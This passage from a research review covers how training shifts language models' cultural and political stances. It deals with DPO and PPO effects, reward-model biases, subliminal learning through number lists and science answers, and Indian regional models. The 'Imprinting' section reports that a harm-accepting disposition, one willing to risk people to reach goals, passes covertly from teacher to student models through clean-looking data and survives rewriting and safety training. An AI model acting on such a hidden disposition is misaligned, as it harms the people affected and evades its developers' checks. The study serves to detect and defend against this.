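Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set by the developer. The loss falls as the ratio of the student's probability to the frozen copy's probability grows for the chosen answer relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer.

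If every answer has a single stance $s$, its probability has two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$$

The first part is how likely the student is to take that stance, and the second is how likely it is to word the answer that way given that stance. When the chosen and rejected answers have the same stance, the first part cancels out in the subtraction, so the loss depends only on wording.

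Suppose 30% of a student's answers support more immigration and 30% oppose it, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Before training, the loss on any pair is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). Training then raises support to 60% and cuts opposition to 10%, without changing the wording within each stance. If the chosen answer supports immigration and the rejected one opposes it, the loss falls to 0.608. If both answers support it, the loss stays at 0.693, so the change in stance does not reduce the loss on that pair.

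Even with this cancellation, training a model to write longer, more confident answers could also make it take sides more often, because it uses the same parameters for style and stance. The effects of pairs that do differ in stance can also cancel out across a dataset, if the supporting answer is preferred about as often as the opposing one.

### What preference training did to stances

Bhatia and colleagues tested this on the students they had already fine-tuned, using UltraFeedback and the human-ranked HH-RLHF. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair and found that in most pairs the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same position (a small "value gap") and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. This was also true of the human-ranked set, so it isn't specific to AI rankings.

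They compared DPO with two other methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a reward model on the pairs to score any answer. The student then generates its own answers and learns to raise their scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) trains directly on the pairs, like DPO, but without a frozen copy. It compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and aims for a fixed margin between them.

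To see whether the small value gap explained the results, Bhatia and colleagues also built a set with a large one. They took 9,453 requests from the two standard sets and had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer supporting a given value and one opposing it. In one version the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in another the opposing answer was. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed:

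| Method | Preference data | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO | Large gap, support chosen | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Large gap, support chosen | +0.84 | +0.53 | +0.44 |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | Large gap, support chosen | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.24 |

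Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data change a model's stance minimally, if at all. That fits DPO's effect on support for climate action, but not SimPO's. SimPO shifted that support by 0.27, nearly twice the 0.15 by which fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues count the 0.15 rise as evidence that fine-tuning sets a model's values. Even DPO made neutral answers on all three topics less likely, by 0.10 to 0.13.

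The value gap explains the DPO results well, as the formula would predict, but not the others. PPO moved support more with UltraFeedback than with the large-gap data on all three topics, and SimPO did so on two of them. This comparison assumes that the UltraFeedback figures, like the large-gap ones, are for a Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat. One reason may be that the version of UltraFeedback in these experiments has 60,908 pairs, more than six times as many as the large-gap set. Another may be that the WildChat students often declined to answer. If GPT-4 marked refusals as unhelpful, training on UltraFeedback would lead these students to answer more often, and some of their neutral replies would become supportive even if its rankings favored no position on climate policy.

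When the opposing answers were marked as chosen, DPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.46 and opposition to abortion by 0.90. Preference training can therefore override stances set by fine-tuning if the answers in each pair disagree clearly enough. Bhatia and colleagues describe PPO as largely preserving those stances, but their figures for students fine-tuned on Alpaca show opposition to immigration rising by 0.37 under PPO. These figures need checking, because the published shifts for a Llama and a Qwen student are identical to two decimal places on every topic.

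All of these results concern general stances. None of them shows whether a student moved closer to the population of a particular country.

### Whose opinions the finished models share

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models with national populations. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had responses from all seven countries in their comparison, and measured how much closer each model's answers were to those from the United States than to those from the other six. They tested four assistants and the pretrained models they were built on. GPT-4 had ranked the preference data for three of the assistants, two of which used UltraFeedback, and people had ranked the data for the fourth, Llama 2 Chat.

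All four assistants had moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. These are the figures for Llama 2, in percentage points of similarity, where a positive number means that the model is closer to the United States:

| Compared with | Pretrained Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The difference between the United States and Germany or Australia hardly changed. Every model was closer to Nigeria than to the United States before assistant training, and closer to the United States afterwards.

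These comparisons are between the pretrained model and the finished assistant, so they include the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the two stages for that model. They also tested Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which had no preference training. It too moved away from opinions in Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to those in the United States, which suggests that fine-tuning alone can be enough. In a separate test, models had to guess the secret word in a game from transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players. Fine-tuning produced most of the gap in favour of American English, and preference training changed it much less. The study is therefore good evidence that assistant training shifts whose opinions a model reflects, but weak evidence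 that AI rankings cause the shift.

### The leanings of reward models and AI judges

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by testing the rankers themselves. It tested two reward models and four AI judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI judges are general assistants instructed to compare answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides on World Values Survey items. With no information about the user, all six rankers favoured answers that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. On the cultural map, they fell in the secular and self-expression quarter, as most teacher models do. They disagreed with each other on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

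This finding is about cultural values and comes closest to showing what a ranker adds. But if GPT-4o writes secular answers more fluently than religious ones, a ranker could choose the secular answers for their quality rather than their values.

Ghate and colleagues also told the rankers about a user's values and preferred style, then had them choose between an answer that matched only the values and one that matched only the style. All six tended to pick the one that matched the style. Five of them also preferred longer answers when told nothing about the user. Rankers like these would produce pairs like those Bhatia and colleagues found in UltraFeedback, which differed a lot in style but little in stance.

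A ranker's bias can also come from its own pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already differed in the same way. When the team trained reward models on identical preference pairs, the difference narrowed early, then levelled off. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained even then. These are general values rather than national ones, but the result means two developers can train on the same rankings and end up rewarding different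 things. It may also help explain how PPO training on UltraFeedback could shift a model's stances, since PPO uses a reward model's scores rather than the pairs alone.

Other tests don't show a uniform American or liberal lean. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models, including one trained on UltraFeedback, with survey answers from demographic groups, mostly within the United States. For the most part, the models best matched the same groups, which were people from the American South and people with less formal education. In *Jury Duty* (2026), AI judges' average ratings of images were in line with those of American raters on American images and Chinese raters on Chinese ones.

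Several studies concern language rather than values. Zhou and colleagues gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect exam answer, one in English and the other in another language. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured the English answer, while others favoured the one in the question's language. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. These gaps were larger in the social sciences and humanities than in mathematics. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a Qwen-based reward model scored most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while Llama-based and Gemma-based ones tended to do so in English.

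Sometimes a ranker may be unable to judge the answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges agree less with people when answers involve culturally specific details. *JuICE* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges often default to middling scores in languages with less training data. Such a ranker adds noise to the labels rather than a consistent skew, but it also fails to reward the answers local readers would have preferred.

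A language model may not pick up even a strong skew in the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with 181 countries as possible answers. Its ranking of about 20 countries closely matched how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). The study had no such polls from other countries, so the match may partly reflect views that are common elsewhere too. But the language model trained with those rewards didn't adopt the ranking, and its preferences among countries stayed close to those of its pretrained model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues think this is because questions about countries seldom came up during preference training, so the reward model's ranking of countries rarely affected the rewards.

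## Value transfer through data that says nothing about values

Research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, suggests that some of a teacher's values could pass to the student even through filtered data. A developer could delete every request for advice and every mention of a custom or country from the teacher's data, then train the student on what is left, such as mathematics, science and code. Some earlier results suggest that this would still help. DeepSeek's students, for example, rarely repeated R1's open censorship after training on its reasoning data.

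### Learning to love cats from numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in an experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A teacher model gets a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cats". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models.

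Their explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, assumes that the teacher and student start with the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ to the shared parameters gives the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\Delta\theta$, where

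$$\Delta\theta\propto J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta\theta\propto\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The second expression measures movement in the direction of the teacher's change. It can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Even lists of numbers can move the student toward the teacher, as long as the trait affects the teacher's numbers at all. The argument doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether it acquires a love of cats. It also doesn't apply to a student with a different base model, whose parameters don't correspond to the teacher's in this way.

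Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in their tests between models that had started from different random parameters, which is consistent with this limit. That was reassuring for regional developers, because a Llama model trained on GPT-4's answers doesn't share a base model with its teacher. Filtering out the value-laden answers should therefore have been enough.

### Opinion mixtures and amplification

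*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, published in October 2026, tests this with opinions instead of animals. The researchers first gave some models known opinions, using questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

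Half of the questions went into training, each in 25 rewordings. For each pair of groups, the researchers made 11 training sets with the same questions. The share of answers from the first group, $p$, rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They trained pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on these sets and measured the result with an agreement score:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

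Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the most common answer of the first and second group, respectively. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees equally often with both groups. If the score is on the same side of 0.5 as $p$ but further from 0.5, the model has amplified the imbalance in its data.

Most of the models amplified the imbalance in their training data. After supervised fine-tuning on 60% Democratic answers, for example, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72. Amplification from supervised fine-tuning averaged between 13 and 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the groups. Adding five times as many exam questions to the party data didn't remove the amplification. On survey questions left out of training, the models still moved towards the more common side in their data, but usually by less than the data's imbalance.

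Part of this amplification arises because the score uses only a model's most likely answer, so a model that learned a 60:40 split perfectly would be scored as if it chose the 60% answer every time. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. But this second score compares a model with the groups' real opinions, which are often close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose "yes", a model that gives "yes" a 60% probability, exactly as in its training data, would get the maximum Democratic score of 1. So neither score shows that supervised fine-tuning made the models more one-sided than their data.

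With DPO, real amplification is easier to explain. The researchers paired the two groups' answers and marked the first group's answer as the chosen one in a share $p$ of the pairs. The DPO loss on such data is lowest when the student's odds of giving the first group's answer have changed by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The study set $\beta$ to 0.1. With 60% of the pairs favouring Democrats, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which would move an evenly divided student to 98% Democratic answers. Real training stops before reaching this minimum, but the models stayed confident after DPO even when their data were balanced.

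The researchers also used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the student's answers to the same question. Training that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least. When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

### Which later training removes a preference

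A developer who finds an unwanted lean in a student may try to remove it with further training. To test this, the researchers further trained each of 11 Llama models on all 11 mixtures. The models' initial agreement scores on the party questions ranged from 0.00 (entirely Republican) to 0.99.

After another round of supervised fine-tuning, every model reached equal agreement with both parties when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its starting point, as expected from the fine-tuning loss.

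DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started because, when $p$ is 0.5, the factor in the formula is 1 and the loss is already at its minimum. Reversing a strong preference takes lopsided data. A student that gives Republican answers 99.99% of the time would need about 72% Democratic pairs to become evenly divided. In the experiment, 70% brought the fully Republican model to roughly equal agreement.

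GRPO has a different weakness. The student writes eight answers to a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight pick the same option, they get the same score and the student learns nothing from them. If a model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time, that rate falls to 0.14% at the study's sampling temperature of 0.7, and only about one group in 90 would contain a Democratic answer to reward.

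The table shows how many of the 11 starting models couldn't reach equal agreement with any mixture in the last stage:

| Training after the first fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

With DPO or GRPO alone, at most two of the 11 failed. The longer sequences were a harder test because their middle stage used the same lopsided mixture as the first, leaving the last stage more to undo. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times that of the other two methods.

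A preference that later training has reversed can come back. The researchers gave models 40 more examples with the answers of the party they now disagreed with, then tested them on other questions. Among models that went through three training stages and ended on the opposite side from where they began, 62% to 83% of the answers that matched their new preference flipped, compared with 25% to 28% among models that kept the same preference throughout. The difference was smaller among models with only two stages (35% to 37%, against 20% to 26%). If cultural leanings behave the same way, a student model corrected with native data could regain its teacher's lean after a little more training on the teacher's answers.

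### Opinions passed on through exam questions

For each pair of groups and each sequence of training stages, the researchers then chose two of the opinionated Llama 3.1 8B models, with opposite leanings, as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 exam questions from MMLU, 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 5,000 WinoGrande questions, which involve choosing which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Each answer was only one digit or letter on WinoGrande and MMLU, but a written-out solution on GSM8K.

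Three smaller pretrained models learned from these answers and then took the opinion survey. The researchers defined the preference gap as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{pref}}=\mathrm{Agr}(S^{+})-\mathrm{Agr}(S^{-})$$

where $S^{+}$ is the student of the teacher that leaned towards the first group and $S^{-}$ is the student of the one that leaned towards the second. A positive gap means that the students' opinions differ in the same direction as their teachers'. These are the averages, in percentage points:

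| Model | Questions used to train the teachers | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student family, every task, every pair of groups and every sequence of training stages, but it was small. On the 100 party questions, a gap of 3.6 points would mean that the two students differed on about four answers. The students picked up between 2% and 13% of the difference between their teachers. The student from the teachers' own family, Llama, didn't have the largest gap, so transfer didn't depend on a shared family.

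In some of this transfer, the students may have learned a preference for certain option numbers rather than an opinion. After the teachers' opinion training, the share of WinoGrande questions they answered with "1" ranged from 13% to 95%, although "1" was correct for 51%. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the evangelical majority's answer had a higher number than the other group's. A student that had only learned to prefer higher numbers would therefore seem to share evangelical opinions.

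The results support this suspicion. Transfer was strongest for religion and when the teacher was trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The two teachers trained this way on religion also differed most in how often they answered "1" (by 65 points). Reversing the order of the survey options usually reversed the leanings of the opinion-trained models.

Option numbers can't explain all of these results, because the gap was also positive for MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and for GSM8K, which has no options. But testing the students with the survey options in reverse order would give a better estimate of how much of the teachers' opinions they had picked up.

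### Correct science answers and harm avoidance

*Imprinting*, also from October 2026, reports a much larger effect for a safety trait. The teachers were an unaltered copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and two trained copies, one taught to accept a risk of human harm to achieve a goal and the other to avoid it. They answered questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The researchers kept only the questions that all three teachers had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. The students therefore learned from the same questions, and none of their data included a harmful request or a refusal.

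The students were Qwen2.5 7B, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. The test, ManagerBench, puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. These are the percentages of scenarios in which the models avoided harm:

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two altered versions |
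|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

The gaps between students were 88% and 75% as large as the gap between their teachers. Qwen2.5 is an older relative of the teacher, so the Granite result is better evidence that transfer doesn't need a shared base model. These results contrast with the opinion experiment, possibly because a worked solution gives a student many more words to learn from than a single digit or letter does.

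The results were weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with altered versions of Mistral Small 3.2 as teachers. Ministral's students kept the expected order with smaller differences, while Granite's three students hardly differed. The size of the gap between teachers doesn't explain this, because the Mistral teachers' harm avoidance differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers'. The students' willingness to fulfil harmful requests also didn't consistently follow their teacher's disposition. Students picked up a particular way of weighing goals against harm, rather than a general level of safety.

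To find what carried the disposition, the researchers looked for "divergence tokens". At each point in an answer, they gave both altered teachers the same preceding text and compared their most likely next tokens. A token counted as divergent if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted something else. About 2% of tokens qualified, many of them ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". When the researchers left these tokens out of the loss, the gap fell to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens hardly changed Qwen2.5's gap and slightly widened Granite's. Performance on science questions stayed about the same, so the divergence tokens mattered much more for the disposition than for the skill.

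A student can also pick up the disposition without reading anything its teacher wrote. In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers to knowledge questions and the teachers only scored them. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite.

### What rewriting and later training leave behind

If a teacher's choice of words carries its disposition, having another model rewrite the teacher's answers might remove that disposition. *Imprinting* tested this by using each of the three student models as a rewriter for all three students. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. When Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, about two thirds of the words it kept from the divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

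The rewriters also passed on leanings of their own. Qwen2.5 avoided harm 18.6 points more often than before any distillation when trained on Granite's rewrites of the unaltered teacher's answers, and 14.5 points less often when trained on Ministral's rewrites of them. A language model that translates instruction data might have the same effect, though the study didn't test translation.

Later preference training raised harm avoidance but did not remove the difference between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unaltered one. DPO on general safety data raised harm avoidance from 28.1% to 65.5% in Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher, and from 44.7% to 72.5% in Granite students of the unaltered one. The difference shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0 for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5. Granite's result could be good enough in practice, because the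 student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up avoiding harm more often than the unaltered teacher did.

Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students and sharply reduced their science scores. In the opinion experiment, another round of supervised fine-tuning always removed the lean, but the new data answered the same survey questions as the test. The safety data concerned harmful requests, while the test concerned business decisions. A developer who wants to correct a student's stance on arranged marriage may therefore need data about arranged marriage, not just general data about respecting cultures.

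### The dispute over how general the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each of a model's weight matrices $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the two matrices are, and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

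Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, using 10,000 lists per dataset. In Qwen, a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. A Llama 3.1 model showed no transfer.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, which tells the model what it is. With Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the prompt only for the test, the figure was at most 13.1%. Activating the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for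 a trait to spread.

Tang and colleagues asked instead which shared properties are strictly necessary. They used small pretrained models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo with 1 billion, because versions exist that differ only in their random starting parameters or their pretraining data. They trained each student on the numbers of an animal-loving teacher, and a matching control on numbers from an unaltered model. Because they tried many training settings, they counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did:

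| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

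Every row is well above chance. Transfer also occurred when all of Pythia's parameters were trained without LoRA. Transfer therefore requires neither a shared base model nor LoRA. But it was far stronger with a shared base, and in Pythia the strongest results between different models often followed training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The best learning rate for LoRA changes with its rank, and training all the parameters can require far more data, so an experiment with fixed settings can miss transfer that would appear under other settings. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile under common settings, while Tang and colleagues found that it's possible under many. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why the effect varies in strength. A steering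 vector is a direction that produces a trait when added to a model's internal activity. The paper finds that these vectors are partly made up of components specific to one model, which help that model predict trait-biased numbers but are less reliable in others.

The safety results in *Imprinting* don't fit easily on either side. The students trained on science questions and were tested on managing an operation, yet the results held despite this change of context, which would probably have removed the preference for wolves. But those students, like the ones in the opinion experiment, trained with adapters. Neither study shows how much would transfer between model families if developers trained all of a large student's parameters.

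### How hidden the signal is

Data that looks clean to a reader can still contain a detectable trace of the model that produced it. Tang and colleagues replaced their teacher model's number lists with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore the teacher's preference for certain numbers.

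The trace is easier to find when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not just its text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, students continued passages that didn't mention animals, and a teacher with a preference for bears supplied its probabilities for each next token. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. Deleting "Thanksgiving" from a text wouldn't stop a teacher from giving the word a high probability wherever a holiday might come up, and a student could learn from that probability.

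*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes a detector for hidden biases in ordinary text. It converts answers into numerical summaries of their meaning, subtracts the summaries of clean answers, and compares the difference with a list of possible topics. It scored 0.83 at identifying a bias's topic when the researchers knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different teachers seemed to express the same bias in different vocabulary. A regional developer usually knows which model wrote the data, but would still need clean answers for comparison, and no available model is known to be free of cultural skew.

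### From cats and party politics to culture

None of these studies measured whether a student moved towards the values of a particular country. They tested the opinions of American parties, education levels and religious groups, a trade-off between goals and safety, and preferences for animals. Some tests also covered preferences for trees, colours and bands. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* comes closest to studying culture, reporting that positive sentiment towards the United Kingdom or Catholicism can pass between model families through normal-looking text. No published experiment seems to have used teachers with different national value profiles.

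The size of such an effect is hard to predict from existing results. Suppose an American teacher gives individualist advice 20 percentage points more often than the student's base model. If the student picked up 2% to 13% of that difference, as in the opinion experiment, it would give such advice 0.4 to 2.6 points more often than before, which most surveys of models couldn't detect. If it picked up 75% to 88%, as with harm avoidance and the Qwen teachers, the increase would be 15 to 18 points, and anyone comparing its advice with the base model's would notice.

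Researchers also gave most of the teachers their traits on purpose, through an instruction or a short, narrow round of training. Narrow training can have odd side effects, like the habit of answering "1", which a skew acquired over months of ordinary training might not have. How a teacher acquires a trait can also affect how much of it passes on. When Tang and colleagues put the statements about bears at the beginning of the teacher's training documents instead of the end, the teacher showed about the same preference for bears but passed on much less of it.

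The design of *Imprinting* would suit a test of whether cultural values transfer. Researchers could train one copy of a teacher model on survey answers from Nigeria and another on answers from Sweden, then have both answer the same science questions. They would train a student on each teacher's correct answers and give both students the World Values Survey. Using unaltered models as teachers would be more realistic, but nearly all the leading models lean towards self-expression values, so it would be hard to find two capable teachers whose values differ enough.

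## What regional and Chinese models show

Laboratory experiments can change one part of a student model's training at a time, but developers of working assistants change several at once, so their finished models show the combined effect. India is the best-studied example because several groups have built models for Indian users, and international surveys record Indians' answers to many of the questions that researchers put to models.

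### Six Indian models and six global ones

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India with six global models, built for no particular region. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, AryaBhatta and Gajendra, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The global models were Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Aya and GPT-4o. Three of the global models are also base models for Indian ones. Sarvam-M comes from Mistral, Airavata and Gajendra from Llama 2, and AryaBhatta from Gemma.

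The ten questions behind the cultural map and opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA tested values, while CulturalBench and NormAd tested everyday practices. The team also asked 115 Indians to write short essays, most of them with suggestions from a model.

India falls in the quarter of the cultural map for traditional and survival values, and no model landed there. With plain English prompts, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India but the Indian ones only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer. Sarvam-M did best of the Indian models, and with some prompts it was closer to India than the United States is. Its base model, Mistral, was closer still.

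### The alignment differential

For the opinion test, Agarwal and colleagues chose 94 questions on which Indians and Americans clearly disagree. They took the similarity score from GlobalOpinionQA, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, and defined a "cultural alignment differential" for each model $m$ and question:

$$\mathrm{CAD}=\mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{India})-\mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{US})$$

A negative value means that the model's answers are closer to American opinion. The size of the differential depends on how much the two countries disagree. The Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's distances from two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries themselves. Dividing by that distance gives the normalised version:

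$$\mathrm{nCAD}=\frac{\mathrm{CAD}}{1-\mathrm{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}$$

A model that answers exactly as Americans do scores −1, and one that answers exactly as Indians do scores +1. One of the questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country (figures are percentages):

| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 17 | 63 | 98 |
| Somewhat bad | 11 | 19 | 1 |
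| Somewhat good | 23 | 13 | under 1 |
| Very good | 30 | 4 | under 1 |
| Refused | 19 | under 1 | under 1 |

If "under 1" is counted as zero, Sarvam-M's similarity is 0.209 with India and 0.569 with the United States, a differential of −0.360. The two countries' similarity to each other is 0.455, so the distance between them is 0.545. Dividing −0.360 by 0.545 gives a normalised differential of −0.66, about two thirds of the largest possible lean towards the United States.

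Sarvam-M's normalised differential averaged −0.22 over all 94 questions, a larger American lean than its Mistral base showed. On the unnormalised measure, Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards American opinion. No model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion when the questions were in English. When they were in Hindi, only AryaBhatta and Gajendra leaned towards Indian opinion, and only slightly.

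The average similarities behind these results are less discouraging. The table compares each base model with the Indian model derived from it. The last column is a rough calculation that divides the average differential by 0.52, the average distance between Indian and American opinion:

| Base and Indian model | Similarity with India | Similarity with US | Approximate lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | −0.19 → −0.21 |
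| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | −0.08 → −0.02 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | −0.08 → 0.00 |
| Gemma → AryaBhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | −0.21 → +0.04 |

All four Indian models compared with their base models are closer to Indian opinion than those bases are. In three of the pairs, the American lean shrinks or disappears. In the fourth, Sarvam-M's lean is only about 0.02 larger than Mistral's. The comparison with an average American also differs here. An average American's similarity to Indian opinion on these questions is 0.48, and four of the six Indian models score higher.

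Some of this improvement may come from models spreading probability more evenly across the answers. A model that gave the five answers on military rule equal probability would have a similarity of 0.86 with India and 0.52 with the United States, because Indians are more evenly divided on the question. Its normalised differential would be +0.64, even though it favoured no answer. Airavata and Gajendra did little better than chance on the NormAd test, so they may well have spread their probability widely on the opinion questions too. The differential can't distinguish a model that has learned Indian opinions from one whose probabilities have just become more even.

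### Customs and writing

CulturalBench has right and wrong answers, so a model can't do well on it by being indecisive. Agarwal and colleagues used 46 of its questions about India and 20 about the United States. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Base and Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
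| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |
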